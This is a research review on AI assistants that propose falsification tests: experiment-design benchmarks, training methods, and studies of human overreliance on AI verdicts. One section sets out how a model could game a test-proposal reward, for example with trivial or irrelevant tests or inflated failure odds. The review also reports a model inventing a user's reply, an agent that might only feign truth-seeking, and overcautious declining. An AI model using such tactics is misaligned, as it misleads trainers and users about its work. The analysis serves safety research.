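The average score was 14.81 out of 30, and the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 18.62. The models were better at deciding what kinds of experiments to run than at choosing the materials. Claude averaged 4.62 for its further analyses but 2.01 for its datasets. Web search didn't help, as five of the seven models scored about the same with it and GPT-5.2 fell from 18.22 to 16.77.

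A low score for datasets may mean that a model chose badly, or that it chose reasonable datasets different from the paper's. The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the models tested. It came second and may have favored plans like its own. Liu and colleagues give high scores to complete research programs, whereas Lit2Test's judge rewards the smallest experiment that could settle the question, which is what a user with one afternoon needs.

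The models in both benchmarks are older than today's strongest, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

### Scoring an experiment by its information

A simulated world lets researchers measure how informative an experiment is without relying on a judge's opinion. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li et al., 2025) presents ten scientific problems as computer programs. In one, a language model chooses the ages at which to measure dugongs, a kind of sea mammal, to work out how they grow. Each program has hidden settings, such as the growth rate, that determine what the model observes.

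Because Gandhi and colleagues know the program, they can estimate the expected information gain of any experiment a model chooses. They draw settings at random, simulate the result of the experiment, and calculate

log [ P(result, given the settings that produced it) ÷ average P(result, given other random settings) ]

They repeat this many times and average the results. The fraction is a likelihood ratio that compares the true settings with a mixture of alternatives. The benchmark compares a model's choice with the best of 100 random experiments (*Model Discovery Agent*, 2026).

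Gandhi and colleagues found that every model they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, struggled both to choose experiments and to explain the data. Those models are now old. The score also depends on the true answer being among the listed possibilities, which nobody can guarantee for an open research question.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) used real biological data instead. A typical hypothesis was that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. Scientists had already tested each hypothesis directly, but the models saw only results from related experiments, such as tests of the same drug in other cells, and had to state the probability that the hypothesis was true.

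Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol would rate the true one higher about three-quarters of the time. But their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that they scored no better than a forecaster who always said 50%. Part of the reason was that the models hadn't been told that half of the hypotheses were true, and telling them so helped somewhat. They also changed their estimates more than each new result justified. An assistant that does the same could propose a good test and then read too much into the outcome.

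Igoe and colleagues then let the models choose which of 16 related experiments to see first. The best prompted model's choice gave 0.062 bits of information on average, compared with 0.023 bits for a random choice. The model's average was a little more than the log search gave in the slow-page example.

A program that calculated the expected information gain of each candidate experiment did better, at 0.155 bits. It used a smaller model that Igoe and colleagues had trained to give well-scaled probabilities. For each candidate, the program simulated one favorable and one unfavorable result and calculated how much uncertainty would remain after each. The trained model had no such advantage when they asked it to pick an experiment directly, so its probabilities helped only when a program used them in an explicit calculation.

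The figure of 0.155 bits may overstate the program's performance, because Igoe and colleagues measured the information with a model from the same trained family. They also tracked how quickly the probability of the correct answer rose as results came in. By that measure, the program needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random selection, but did only slightly better than Opus 5 choosing experiments on its own.

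This study comes closest to comparing verdicts with tests. The models' probabilities were unreliable as verdicts, but their choices of experiment were better than chance. The two scores use different scales, though, and no user had to act on either kind of answer.

### Working around a false assumption

An experiment that is informative in theory can still mislead someone who interprets it using a false assumption. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested whether AI agents could avoid this. Each agent had to measure properties of an unknown material, such as how well it conducts heat. It saw the results of one heating experiment and could design up to four more. To interpret them, it had a simulator that sometimes left out part of the real physics. For each property, the agent then gave a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value.

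The "real" material was a more detailed simulation, so the researchers knew the exact answers and could score the ranges without a model judge. In 38 of the tasks, the simulator lacked some physics and the agent had no correct alternative. Claude Fable 5.2's ranges contained the true answer 99% of the time and GPT-6 Astra's 94%, compared with between 20% and 62% for the other seven models.

In one task, the material's thermal conductivity rose with temperature, but the simulator treated it as constant. Claude Opus 5.5 heated the sample strongly in every experiment and reported a conductivity between 0.80 and 1.75. The true value at room temperature was 0.70. GPT-6 Astra also ran experiments with gentle heating, which hardly changed the sample's temperature, so treating conductivity as constant caused little error. It reported a range of 0.68 to 0.72.

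Explaining the problem and solving it were different skills. Opus 5.5 named the missing physics in 35% of these runs, and even then its ranges missed the true value 23% of the time. When Astra did not name it, its ranges still contained the true value 82% of the time. Weston and colleagues point out that a grader who rewarded correct explanations would overrate models that can describe a flaw but not work around it. Checking predictions wouldn't have exposed the errors either, because in every one of these runs a further hidden measurement fell within the range Opus 5.5 predicted.

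The researchers told Opus 5.5 and two smaller Claude models to widen their ranges, which made no difference. Describing Astra's strategy to them brought their estimates closer to the truth but also narrowed their ranges, so the ranges contained the truth only slightly more often. More reasoning helped Opus 5.5 much more than the advice did. At its second-highest reasoning setting, its ranges contained the truth 97% of the time, up from 62%, though it wrote about 13 times as much text. Older models gained little or nothing from extra reasoning.

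### Do models use the results they get?

One experiment rarely settles a research question, so a good designer uses each result to choose the next experiment. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) reports that models did not do this. The models looked for genes that produce a certain effect when researchers switch them off in human cells. They chose 128 genes in each of five rounds and saw the results after each one. In some runs, Gupta and colleagues shuffled the results so that they were paired with the wrong genes.

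A model that learned from its results should have done worse when they were shuffled. Averaged over five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 53 of the genes when given real results and 54 when given shuffled ones. Two small open models also did about as well either way. On most datasets, simple statistical methods that used the small models' representations of the genes found more genes than the small models did.

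Two groups repeated the experiment with later models. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier et al., 2026) had models look for genes that affect the appearance of cells. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer et al., 2026) used 20 past gene experiments of several kinds. Both studies allowed ten rounds of 100 genes. The scores in the table are comparable only within a study.

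| Study | Model | Score | Real results | No results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Genes found | 53.1 | – | 54.1 |
| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Genes found | 21.8 | 20.1 | – |
| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Genes found | 29.3 | 20.4 | 18.4 |
| Edwards and colleagues | GLM-5.1 | Multiple of random choice | 4.00 | 3.65 | – |
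| Edwards and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multiple of random choice | 4.71 | 4.38 | – |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained no clear benefit from the results, but Sonnet 4.6 found 44% more genes with them than without. Sonnet 4.6's better instruction-following may explain part of the difference. About 45% of the genes Sonnet 4.5 proposed were not on the list of available genes, and the program replaced them with randomly chosen ones.

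After each round, a program also helped Sonnet 4.6 by telling it which opening letters were most common in the names of successful genes. This is a useful hint because related genes often have similar names. *CADS* (2026) shows why such help matters. In its simulated searches, a program with no language model made an average of 2.60 true discoveries with real results and none with missing or shuffled results. Comparing real and shuffled results can therefore show that the whole system learns, but not that the language model does.

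*Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, 2026) looked more directly at the decisions of a model choosing settings for training another AI system. When the researchers swapped the scores of settings the model had already tried, its next proposal changed in every case they tested. Rewriting the same information without changing the values had no comparable effect.

Later models therefore no longer ignore results, but most of their success still comes from prior knowledge. Real results improved the scores of the two models in the table from Edwards and colleagues by only 8% to 10%. Such results helped a specialized program trained on 1,349 earlier experiments much more. The best system used a language model for the first three rounds and the specialized program for the rest.

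These searches also reward models for finding as many genes as possible rather than for testing an idea. A model can score well with positive tests alone, choosing only genes that it expects to work under its current theory.

### What a model judge can certify

A judge can check whether a proposal names a falsifying result, uses a metric that bears on the hypothesis, and fits the stated budget. Lit2Test suggests that judges do this reliably when the faults are obvious. When the researchers planted subtler faults, the judge chose the sound proposal about 78% of the time if the fault was in the metric, but only 54% if it was in the falsifying result. Harmless rewording never changed its choice, so the judge was responding to the content, even though it missed many faults. Some of the planted faults may have been debatable, since two automated checkers often disagreed about which part of a proposal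 was damaged.

A second judge doesn't solve this. Doubao reached the same settled decision as Gemini in 759 of the 950 comparisons where Gemini had been consistent, but both judges read the same text under the same instructions. If a proposal depends on a dataset with faulty labels and doesn't mention the faults, both may approve it.

Nobody ran the experiments that the models proposed for Lit2Test, so no one knows whether the proposals the judge preferred would have settled more questions than the ones it rejected. Researchers could find out by running both proposals from each pair in a random sample. The compute budget for the group on long documents was eight days on a single A100 chip, so a modest sample should be feasible.

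Until then, a judge's approval is weak evidence of how often a false claim would pass the test, or how much a failure would count against a true one. In the slow-page example, a judge can't tell from the proposal how often the switch silently fails, but it can check whether the proposal includes a step to confirm that the switch worked.

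## How can a model be trained to propose such tests?

Training can make an assistant propose more tests, but only with good examples or a way to tell good tests from poor ones. Researchers have tried four methods on related skills: imitating good tests, running a model's tests and rewarding the ones that work, rewarding the information a model obtains, and grading its written proposals. None of their experiments taught an assistant to propose falsification tests to a user, so applying the methods to that task is an extrapolation. The closest experiments taught models to test their own guesses in a game and to write tests for computer programs, while others taught models to ask clarifying questions or plan research.

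### Imitating better tests

Telling models to think in opposites helped them in the number game, but someone had to include the instruction every time. *Failing to Falsify* also tried to make the habit permanent by fine-tuning the models, or training them further on new examples.

A teacher model played 1,600 games with the instruction, using rules that did not appear in the later evaluation. Each game had 45 tests, which gave 72,000 examples. The researchers then removed the instruction and trained a student model to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and next test, given the game so far. They kept the games the teacher lost because they wanted to teach exploration rather than good guessing. The table shows how often each model succeeded in the number game and in the machine game, which was not used in training.

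| Model | Number game | Machine game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 21% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B, given the instruction | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own games with the instruction | 35% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Qwen3-32B's games without the instruction | 44% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Qwen3-32B's games with the instruction | 59% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B, unchanged | 41% | 57% |
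| Qwen3-32B, given the instruction | 61% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on its own games with the instruction | 64% | 77% |

In the number game, training a model on its own games worked about as well as giving it the instruction, although the smaller model's gain could be due to chance (*p* = 0.053). In the machine game, only the larger model clearly improved. The smaller model also gained 23 points in the number game by copying the larger model's ordinary play, with no clear change in its ratio of negative to positive tests. Part of its best result therefore comes from a stronger teacher rather than from learning to think in opposites.

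The researchers also gave the models hard math problems, told them when an answer was wrong, and let them retry up to five times. The trained 8B model solved 60% of problems from a 2025 American high-school contest, compared with 33% for the unchanged model. On a harder set, it solved 40%, compared with 30%. The 32B model's gains were small enough to be due to chance.

In the math experiment, the researchers told the models when their answers were wrong, so the models did not have to look for evidence against those answers themselves. The result suggests that the smaller model became better at changing its approach after being told it was wrong, which would also help a user who reports an unexpected test result. But the experiment had no control model trained on its own games without the instruction, so extra practice at reasoning might explain part of the gain.

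Imitation can also teach a model the style of a good answer without its substance. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a small model on research plans that another model had summarized from published papers. After training, its plans met 3.4% of the grading criteria, down from 12.0%, although the plans it imitated met 24.1%. It copied their style, even using the same first word, but began to ignore explicit requirements. An assistant trained this way could learn to write "if the page stays slow, I was wrong" without learning to choose a test that matters.

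### Rewarding tests that work

When a computer can run a test, training can base the reward on the test's results rather than its wording. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write tests for reported bugs in real software. The model saw the bug report and the faulty code but no repair. A program then ran each test on the faulty code, on the same code with a known correct fix, and on up to eight attempted repairs already labeled as correct or incorrect.

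Tao and colleagues scored each test by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct repairs that pass and the share of incorrect repairs that fail.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The model submits no usable test | −0.2 |
| The test passes on the faulty code or fails on the correct fix | 0 |
| It fails on the faulty code and passes on the fix, with balanced accuracy below 80% | 0.2 |
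| The same, with balanced accuracy from 80% to just under 100% | 0.5 |
| The same, with balanced accuracy of 100% | 1.0 |

They also halved a positive reward if the model took over eight steps more than its shortest attempt with the same reward.

Before training, for 22.2% of bugs, the model wrote a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. Imitating 5,000 examples from a stronger model raised this to 39.6%, and using 10,000 examples did not raise it further. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning helped little, probably because so few attempts received any reward. To train an assistant to propose tests, it would therefore be sensible to start with imitation and then use reinforcement learning.

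Tao and colleagues gave the tests to a separate repair agent. It fixed 61.2% of bugs without tests, 57.3% with tests from the untrained model, and 64.1% with tests from the trained model. In Xu and Wu's study of coding agents, better checks did not noticeably improve repairs, but the same agent wrote both the checks and the repairs. An agent that fails to handle an empty list in its repair can also leave that case out of its test. Having a second agent write the test reduces this risk, although two copies of one model can still misread a bug report in the same way.

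This method needs problems with known answers and tests that a computer can run. Researchers could build slow web pages with known faults, but they could not easily establish which database a company should choose for the next five years. The skill can also transfer unevenly. Tao and colleagues trained their model only on Python, and it wrote valid tests for 58.3% of C++ bugs but 2.4% of Java bugs.

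### Rewarding the information gained

A third method rewards a model for what it learns from the answers to its questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models to notice when a user's question was ambiguous. For example, if a user asks for a figure from a financial table that covers both 2018 and 2019, a useful response is to ask which year the user means.

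An unchanged copy of the model scored each clarifying question. It calculated the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

If the copy's probabilities are accurate, the average of this score over many conversations is the expected information gain. A single score can be negative, because even a good test sometimes gives a misleading result.

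When rewarded only for this gain and the accuracy of its final answer, the model asked for clarification on just 17% of ambiguous questions. Li and colleagues added a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous question or for asking about a clear one. The model then asked about 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.744 without the reward for information and 0.683 with neither that reward nor the bonus and penalty.

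A clarifying question reveals what the user means, not whether a claim is true. Researchers could adapt the method by replacing the user's reply with a test result and the correct answer with a known fault. Real test results would be less reliable than the replies in the training conversations, where another language model played a user who knew the intended meaning and answered helpfully.

Another option is to let a program choose the test, as Yuh and colleagues did without training the language model. Their program needs each explanation as an equation that predicts the result of every possible experiment, and a developer's suspicions about why a page is slow rarely come in that form.

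### Grading the written proposal

If nobody can run the proposed test during training, a model judge can grade its description. In their main experiment, Goel and colleagues used 6,872 research goals from machine-learning papers, and each goal had ten criteria for a good plan. The judge counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, including being cost-efficient and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words. The judge was an unchanged copy of the model in training, but only the judge was given the criteria.

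For 100 goals, experts compared the model's plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time overall and 72.5% of the time on soundness, which included considering competing hypotheses and designing robust tests. But they found the trained model's plans more feasible only 36.4% of the time, and clearer to carry out only 43.7% of the time.

As training continued, the judge became less reliable. After about 120 steps, its overall scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger judge that took no part in training. Later plans contained unnecessary details that may have led the weaker judge to overrate them. It also rated the plans as increasingly cost-efficient, while the stronger judge rated them as less so. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100.

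The six fields that Lit2Test requires could serve as a rubric for falsification tests. But Goel and colleagues' training did worst on feasibility, so a rubric for an assistant would also need to include whether the particular user can run the test. The judge would need enough information about the user to assess this.

### A reward for information minus cost

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trained models to ask questions with a reward that included cost. It scored how much of the needed answer the conversation covered, then subtracted a fixed amount for each turn. A similar reward for proposed tests would be

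reward = expected information gain − *c* × minutes of the user's time

where *c* is the price of a minute in bits.

The slow page in the earlier example has three possible causes: the query (probability 0.48), the images (0.32) and the drawing (0.20). The assistant could propose switching the query off, which takes one minute, or loading a saved copy of its results, which takes ten. The claim being tested is that the query is the cause, so the table includes only information about that claim. The numbers are invented.

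| Step | Switching off the query | Loading a saved copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast page if the query is to blame | 95% | 95% |
| If the images are to blame | 10% | 10% |
| If the drawing is to blame | 90% | 10% |
| Expected information gain | 0.272 bits | 0.618 bits |
| Reward if a minute costs 0.02 bits | 0.272 − 0.02 = 0.252 | 0.618 − 0.20 = 0.418 |
| Reward if a minute costs 0.05 bits | 0.272 − 0.05 = 0.222 | 0.618 − 0.50 = 0.118 |

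With the lower time penalty, the assistant should propose the saved copy, because it also rules out the drawing. With the higher penalty, it should propose the quick switch. The two tests have equal rewards when the penalty is about 0.038 bits per minute. No single penalty suits everyone, since a developer whose site is losing customers values a minute more than one preparing next month's release. Training would therefore have to vary the penalty and tell the assistant how urgent the problem is.

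### How a model could game the reward

Suppose the assistant proposes checking whether the page sends any requests to the database, and says that if it sends none, the query is not the cause of the problem. That result would rule out the query, but any page that uses a database will pass the test. If the reward relies on the assistant's own estimates, the assistant can get a large reward by exaggerating the chance that the claim will fail.

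To measure the chance that a test passes a false claim, researchers could build 50 pages with a slow query and 50 with other faults, then run the proposed test on all 100. The claim that the query is to blame is false on the second 50, and a test that checks for database requests would pass it every time. If images and drawing cause those faults in the same proportions as before, the false-pass rate is about 41% for the switch and 10% for the saved copy. Their balanced accuracies of about 77% and 93% would fall in the 0.2 and 0.5 bands of Tao and colleagues' scale.

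Scoring must also include the pages where the claim is true, because otherwise a model could get full marks by proposing tests that every claim fails. For example, the test "If the page takes more than a millisecond to load with the query off, the query is not to blame" would reject every claim, true or false. Planted faults are also limited to those the researchers thought of, so a separate evaluation should use faults that engineers have found on real sites.

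A model could also propose trivial tests because they take almost no time. Reloading the page takes five seconds and might yield 0.02 bits. If the reward were bits per minute, reloading would score 0.24 and the saved copy only 0.06. Subtracting 0.02 bits for each minute a test takes puts them in the right order, with 0.018 for reloading and 0.418 for the saved copy. But the reward for reloading is still slightly positive, so a model might add it to every answer. Subtracting another 0.05 bits per proposal would make that reward negative and leave the two useful tests well above zero. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* similarly gives a low score to questions that make no progress.

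Penalizing tests also discourages the assistant from proposing one when it could just answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained models to decline questions that could not be answered. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model became much more cautious and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. An assistant rewarded only for good tests might likewise propose one in response to a simple factual question, such as what the capital of France is.

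A third way to game the reward is to name a falsifying outcome unrelated to the claim, such as "if the server's disk is full, the query is not to blame." This proposal would get full marks under a rubric that only requires a falsifying outcome. Running the check on the planted pages would expose the problem, because the disk would be full equally often whether the query or the images were at fault. If nobody can run the check, a separate model could predict its result under each explanation without being told which one the assistant favors. The proposal would get no reward if the predictions were the same. This safeguard is untested, and the second model could make the same mistakes as the assistant.

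The assistant must not control the scoring or the test results. When Li and colleagues let the model being trained score its own questions, its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. In some failed conversations, the model asked a question and then answered it instead of waiting for the user. An assistant could invent a test result in the same way, so the training program should run the test and supply the result.

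### Do ordinary ratings punish proposed tests?

A reward for good tests may have to compete with the ratings already used to train assistants. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that these ratings discourage models from asking questions. Raters usually compare single replies, so a complete answer that guesses what the user meant can look better than a question that leads to the right answer later. Their experiment tested a remedy but did not test this explanation.

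Their remedy was to judge a clarifying question only after the user had replied and the assistant had given its final answer. If a direct answer did just as well, they preferred it. Simulated users supplied the replies and the ratings. Across three small models, this improved a measure of answer accuracy by 4% to 5% compared with rating single assistant responses.

Graders could rate proposed tests in the same way. They could judge a test's value more easily if they saw its result and the assistant's conclusion as well as the proposal. This would take more work than rating single replies, because someone would have to run or simulate each test.

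Reward models could also score a proposed test lower because of its length, since a test with a named outcome and a check on the equipment takes more words than a bare verdict. Several of the newer reward models studied by Fein and colleagues tended to penalize long answers, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. But the long answers in that study averaged 477 words, and a useful test may need only two sentences.

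Researchers could measure the effect directly by asking people to rate pairs of answers with the same verdict, length and confidence, only one of which includes a test. They could then show the raters the test's result and ask them to rate the pairs again. If the answer with the test was rated lower the first time but not the second, that would suggest raters had undervalued it because they did not yet know the result.

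### Training for truth-seeking

Most of these methods need a known answer or a published plan to grade against. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* (Clymer, 2025) proposes grading how an AI agent investigates a question instead of whether the grader agrees with its conclusion. Graders would assess how well the agent updates its beliefs from evidence and whether it identifies important uncertainties. It would be natural for them to reward good test proposals too, though Clymer does not single these out.

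Developers would choose questions on which graders have no strong views, so that graders don't reward answers for agreeing with them. Clymer's example is asking how student loan policies will affect university enrollment rather than whether guns should be legalized. Developers could also train several agents under slightly different conditions and combine their advice. They could test whether the training worked by withholding everything written after 2020 and seeing if the agents forecast later events or rediscover important results.

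Clymer proposes this method without testing it experimentally, and describes several ways it could fail. Graders' politics may still affect how they judge apparently neutral questions. Agents that investigate easy questions honestly may not do the same with questions too hard for people to grade. An agent whose real goal is approval could learn to appear to seek the truth, so Clymer says developers would first need other ways to rule out serious misalignment.

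One commenter argues that the real danger is work that is subtly wrong and hard to tell from good work. Clymer replies that agents can be trained to look for such mistakes, and will find them to the extent that people can. That leaves mistakes that graders can't recognize by reading. Running a proposed test could expose some of these, because a grader who can't follow an agent's reasoning may still see that its prediction was wrong.

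## Do people judge better when the AI withholds its verdict?

Even if training produces an assistant that proposes good tests, the user still has to reach a conclusion. Researchers who study AI advice have asked whether people judge better when the AI supplies evidence but no conclusion. Their experiments are closer to this proposal than the games and benchmarks are, because people make the final judgment. But in nearly all of them the AI has already gathered the evidence, and very few involve a test.

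The main reason to withhold a verdict is overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice when one would have done better without it. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, measured this by having 108 people answer questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. On questions where the AI was wrong, people gave 203 correct answers on their own. After seeing the suggestion, they switched to a wrong answer in 94 of those cases (46%). They switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 19 times.

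### Evidence about the user's own idea

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you which decision is right and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most decision-support software behaves like Bluster, and proposes an alternative, Evaluative AI, that behaves like Prudence.

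In Miller's main example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The software narrows these to three without ranking them, and the doctor chooses one to explore. If the doctor chooses basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the software lists the lesion's location and scarring as evidence for it, and its itchiness and asymmetric shape as evidence against. Because the software doesn't recommend one diagnosis over the others, the doctor has less reason to fixate on a single answer.

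Miller intends this for decisions that are important and infrequent enough to justify the time. He accepts that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence is unlikely to feel easier. At one of his talks, only three of more than 100 listeners preferred Bluster. But he also cites experiments in which people liked an AI system least when it made them think before seeing its advice.

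A proposed test goes a step further than Evaluative AI. The doctor in the example weighs facts that are already available, whereas a biopsy would produce a new one. Miller cites one study of people who tested their ideas, Rudolph's 2003 research on trainee anesthesiologists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on an idea quickly and then looked for evidence against it. The more able trainees may have been the ones who worked this way, but the result somewhat supports giving a user a likely cause together with a test of it.

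### Two trials with different results

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) reported the first controlled trial of the idea in *Towards the New XAI*. They gave 302 people six facts about each of 12 houses and asked whether its price was low, medium or high. A program calculated how strongly each fact counted for or against each price, using the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. One group saw the program's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence about all three prices but no prediction.

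The Brier score in the table measures the error in people's stated probabilities, so lower is better.

| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence about all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

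The middle column shows that hiding the prediction did not help by itself. People agreed with the program less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their judgments were no better overall. They improved only when they also saw evidence about the other prices. No group saw the prediction together with all the evidence, so the trial can't show whether hiding the prediction contributed to that improvement. No group worked unaided either, so the trial can't show whether people who agreed with a wrong prediction would have made the same mistake alone.

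*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) filled both gaps. Its 375 participants in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, using 20 facts such as age and education. The AI's recommendation was a probability, and its evidence was a list of facts for and against the person earning more than the median.

| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
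|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (Evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). With only four estimates per person, the trial could have missed a small benefit, but there was no sign of one, since the group with evidence on request was the least accurate on average. Withholding the recommendation also didn't lead people to examine the facts more closely. When explaining their decisions, people without AI help mentioned an average of 3.1 of the 20 facts, compared with 1.6 in the Evaluative AI group.

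The two trials differed in several ways that could explain the results. Kornowicz put the evidence behind two buttons because Miller wanted users to control what they see. Only 63% of the participants with these buttons opened evidence in every round. Le and colleagues showed the evidence from the start. Their task also had fewer facts to weigh and three possible answers instead of two.

The AI's accuracy may have mattered even more. Le and colleagues chose houses so that the program was wrong about half of them, while Kornowicz's AI was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the experiment. In the house trial, replacing the prediction with evidence about all three prices made people about 7 percentage points more likely to reject a correct prediction and 21 points less likely to accept a wrong one. If everyone who rejected a wrong prediction found the right price, and people behaved the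 same way however accurate the program was, showing the prediction and showing the evidence would produce equally many right answers when the program was right 76% of the time. Above that, showing the prediction would do better. Kornowicz's AI was right 75% of the time, so by this rough calculation there should be almost no difference.

### Does it matter if people demand less evidence?

Two displays can lead to equally accurate judgments but different mistakes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present in each set. The sets included misleading words, and the AI was right 70% of the time. One group had no help, and another could explore the evidence without a recommendation. The other three groups received a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives.

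Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups. People given only evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given only a recommendation. The recommendation was therefore better on speed and accuracy alone.

Benk and Miller then used signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish real themes from false ones (their sensitivity) from how much evidence they demand before saying yes (their threshold). They calculated the threshold as

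*c* = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real themes that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false themes they accept. Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A threshold of zero favors neither answer, and a higher threshold means the person demands more evidence before accepting a theme.

People without help were strict, with an estimated threshold of 1.16. The recommendation lowered it by 0.19 on its own, by 0.34 with an explanation, and by 0.21 with tools for exploring alternatives. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance. But the difference between this and the 0.19 for a recommendation alone is also small, given a standard error of 0.06 on each figure. The clearest finding is therefore that recommendations with explanations lowered the threshold.

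To illustrate such a shift, suppose someone's sensitivity is 1, an invented but moderate value. With a threshold of 1.16, that person accepts 25% of real themes and 5% of false ones. Lowering the threshold by 0.34 raises these figures to 37% and 9%. The person now accepts a theme when the evidence favors it by a likelihood ratio of 2.3 to 1, down from 3.2 to 1.

Whether that is a fault depends on how bad each mistake is. If half of the themes are real and both mistakes are equally bad, the lower threshold is better, since it raises the person's accuracy from 60% to 64%. Benk and Miller have in mind a forensic analyst who matches suspects to evidence, where nearly doubling the false matches could nearly double the false accusations. For a developer deciding what to investigate next, missing the real cause may be the worse mistake.

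More worryingly, Benk and Miller found that thresholds fell with no significant difference in sensitivity between the groups. People who used the recommendations well would have demanded less evidence after a yes recommendation and more after a no, which would have helped them distinguish real themes from false ones. An overseer who approves an AI's work should set the threshold according to how much harm a wrong approval would do, and these results suggest that a recommendation can lower it without the overseer intending to.

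### Checking an AI's facts

The closest evidence about overseers comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied people who rated the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a judgment.

Across 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of the raters was 71.3% accurate. Jain and colleagues therefore used the AI's verdicts for the other sentences and looked for the best way to help people judge these 280.

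The study compared nine forms of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 raters for each. Only one form significantly improved overall accuracy, raising it from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters in that group saw the search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or judgment. When the AI's hidden judgment was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance.

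Adding the AI's reasoning and judgment raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The judgment also caused overreliance when shown with only a confidence score, but did not clearly do so when shown alone. Search results without selected quotations made little difference either way, as did showing opposing cases in a simple form of debate.

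The quotations may have helped because they can be accurate even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. Raters can notice the mistake by reading the quotation, whereas reading the AI's reasoning may lead them to repeat it. Test results have the same advantage.

Jain and colleagues then combined the AI's confident judgments with majority votes from raters who saw the evidence. The combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% for raters without help and 87.7% for the AI alone. Some of the raters who saw the evidence had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the two-point gain over raters without help.

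By a later round, practice had raised unaided accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, the evidence no longer made a clear difference, perhaps because raters had learned to find it themselves. The AI's full output, including its judgment and confidence, now made raters significantly less accurate than having no help, which strengthens the case for withholding the verdict. Proposed tests, like the evidence, might become less useful with experience, since a developer who has fixed many slow pages already knows to try switching off the query.

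Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found similar overreliance when 162 people checked answers that an AI had extracted from science news articles. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong. Each person saw either the full article, the three most relevant passages, or another AI's explanation of the answer. The table's two middle columns are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

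| Support | Seconds per answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 74% | 85.7% |
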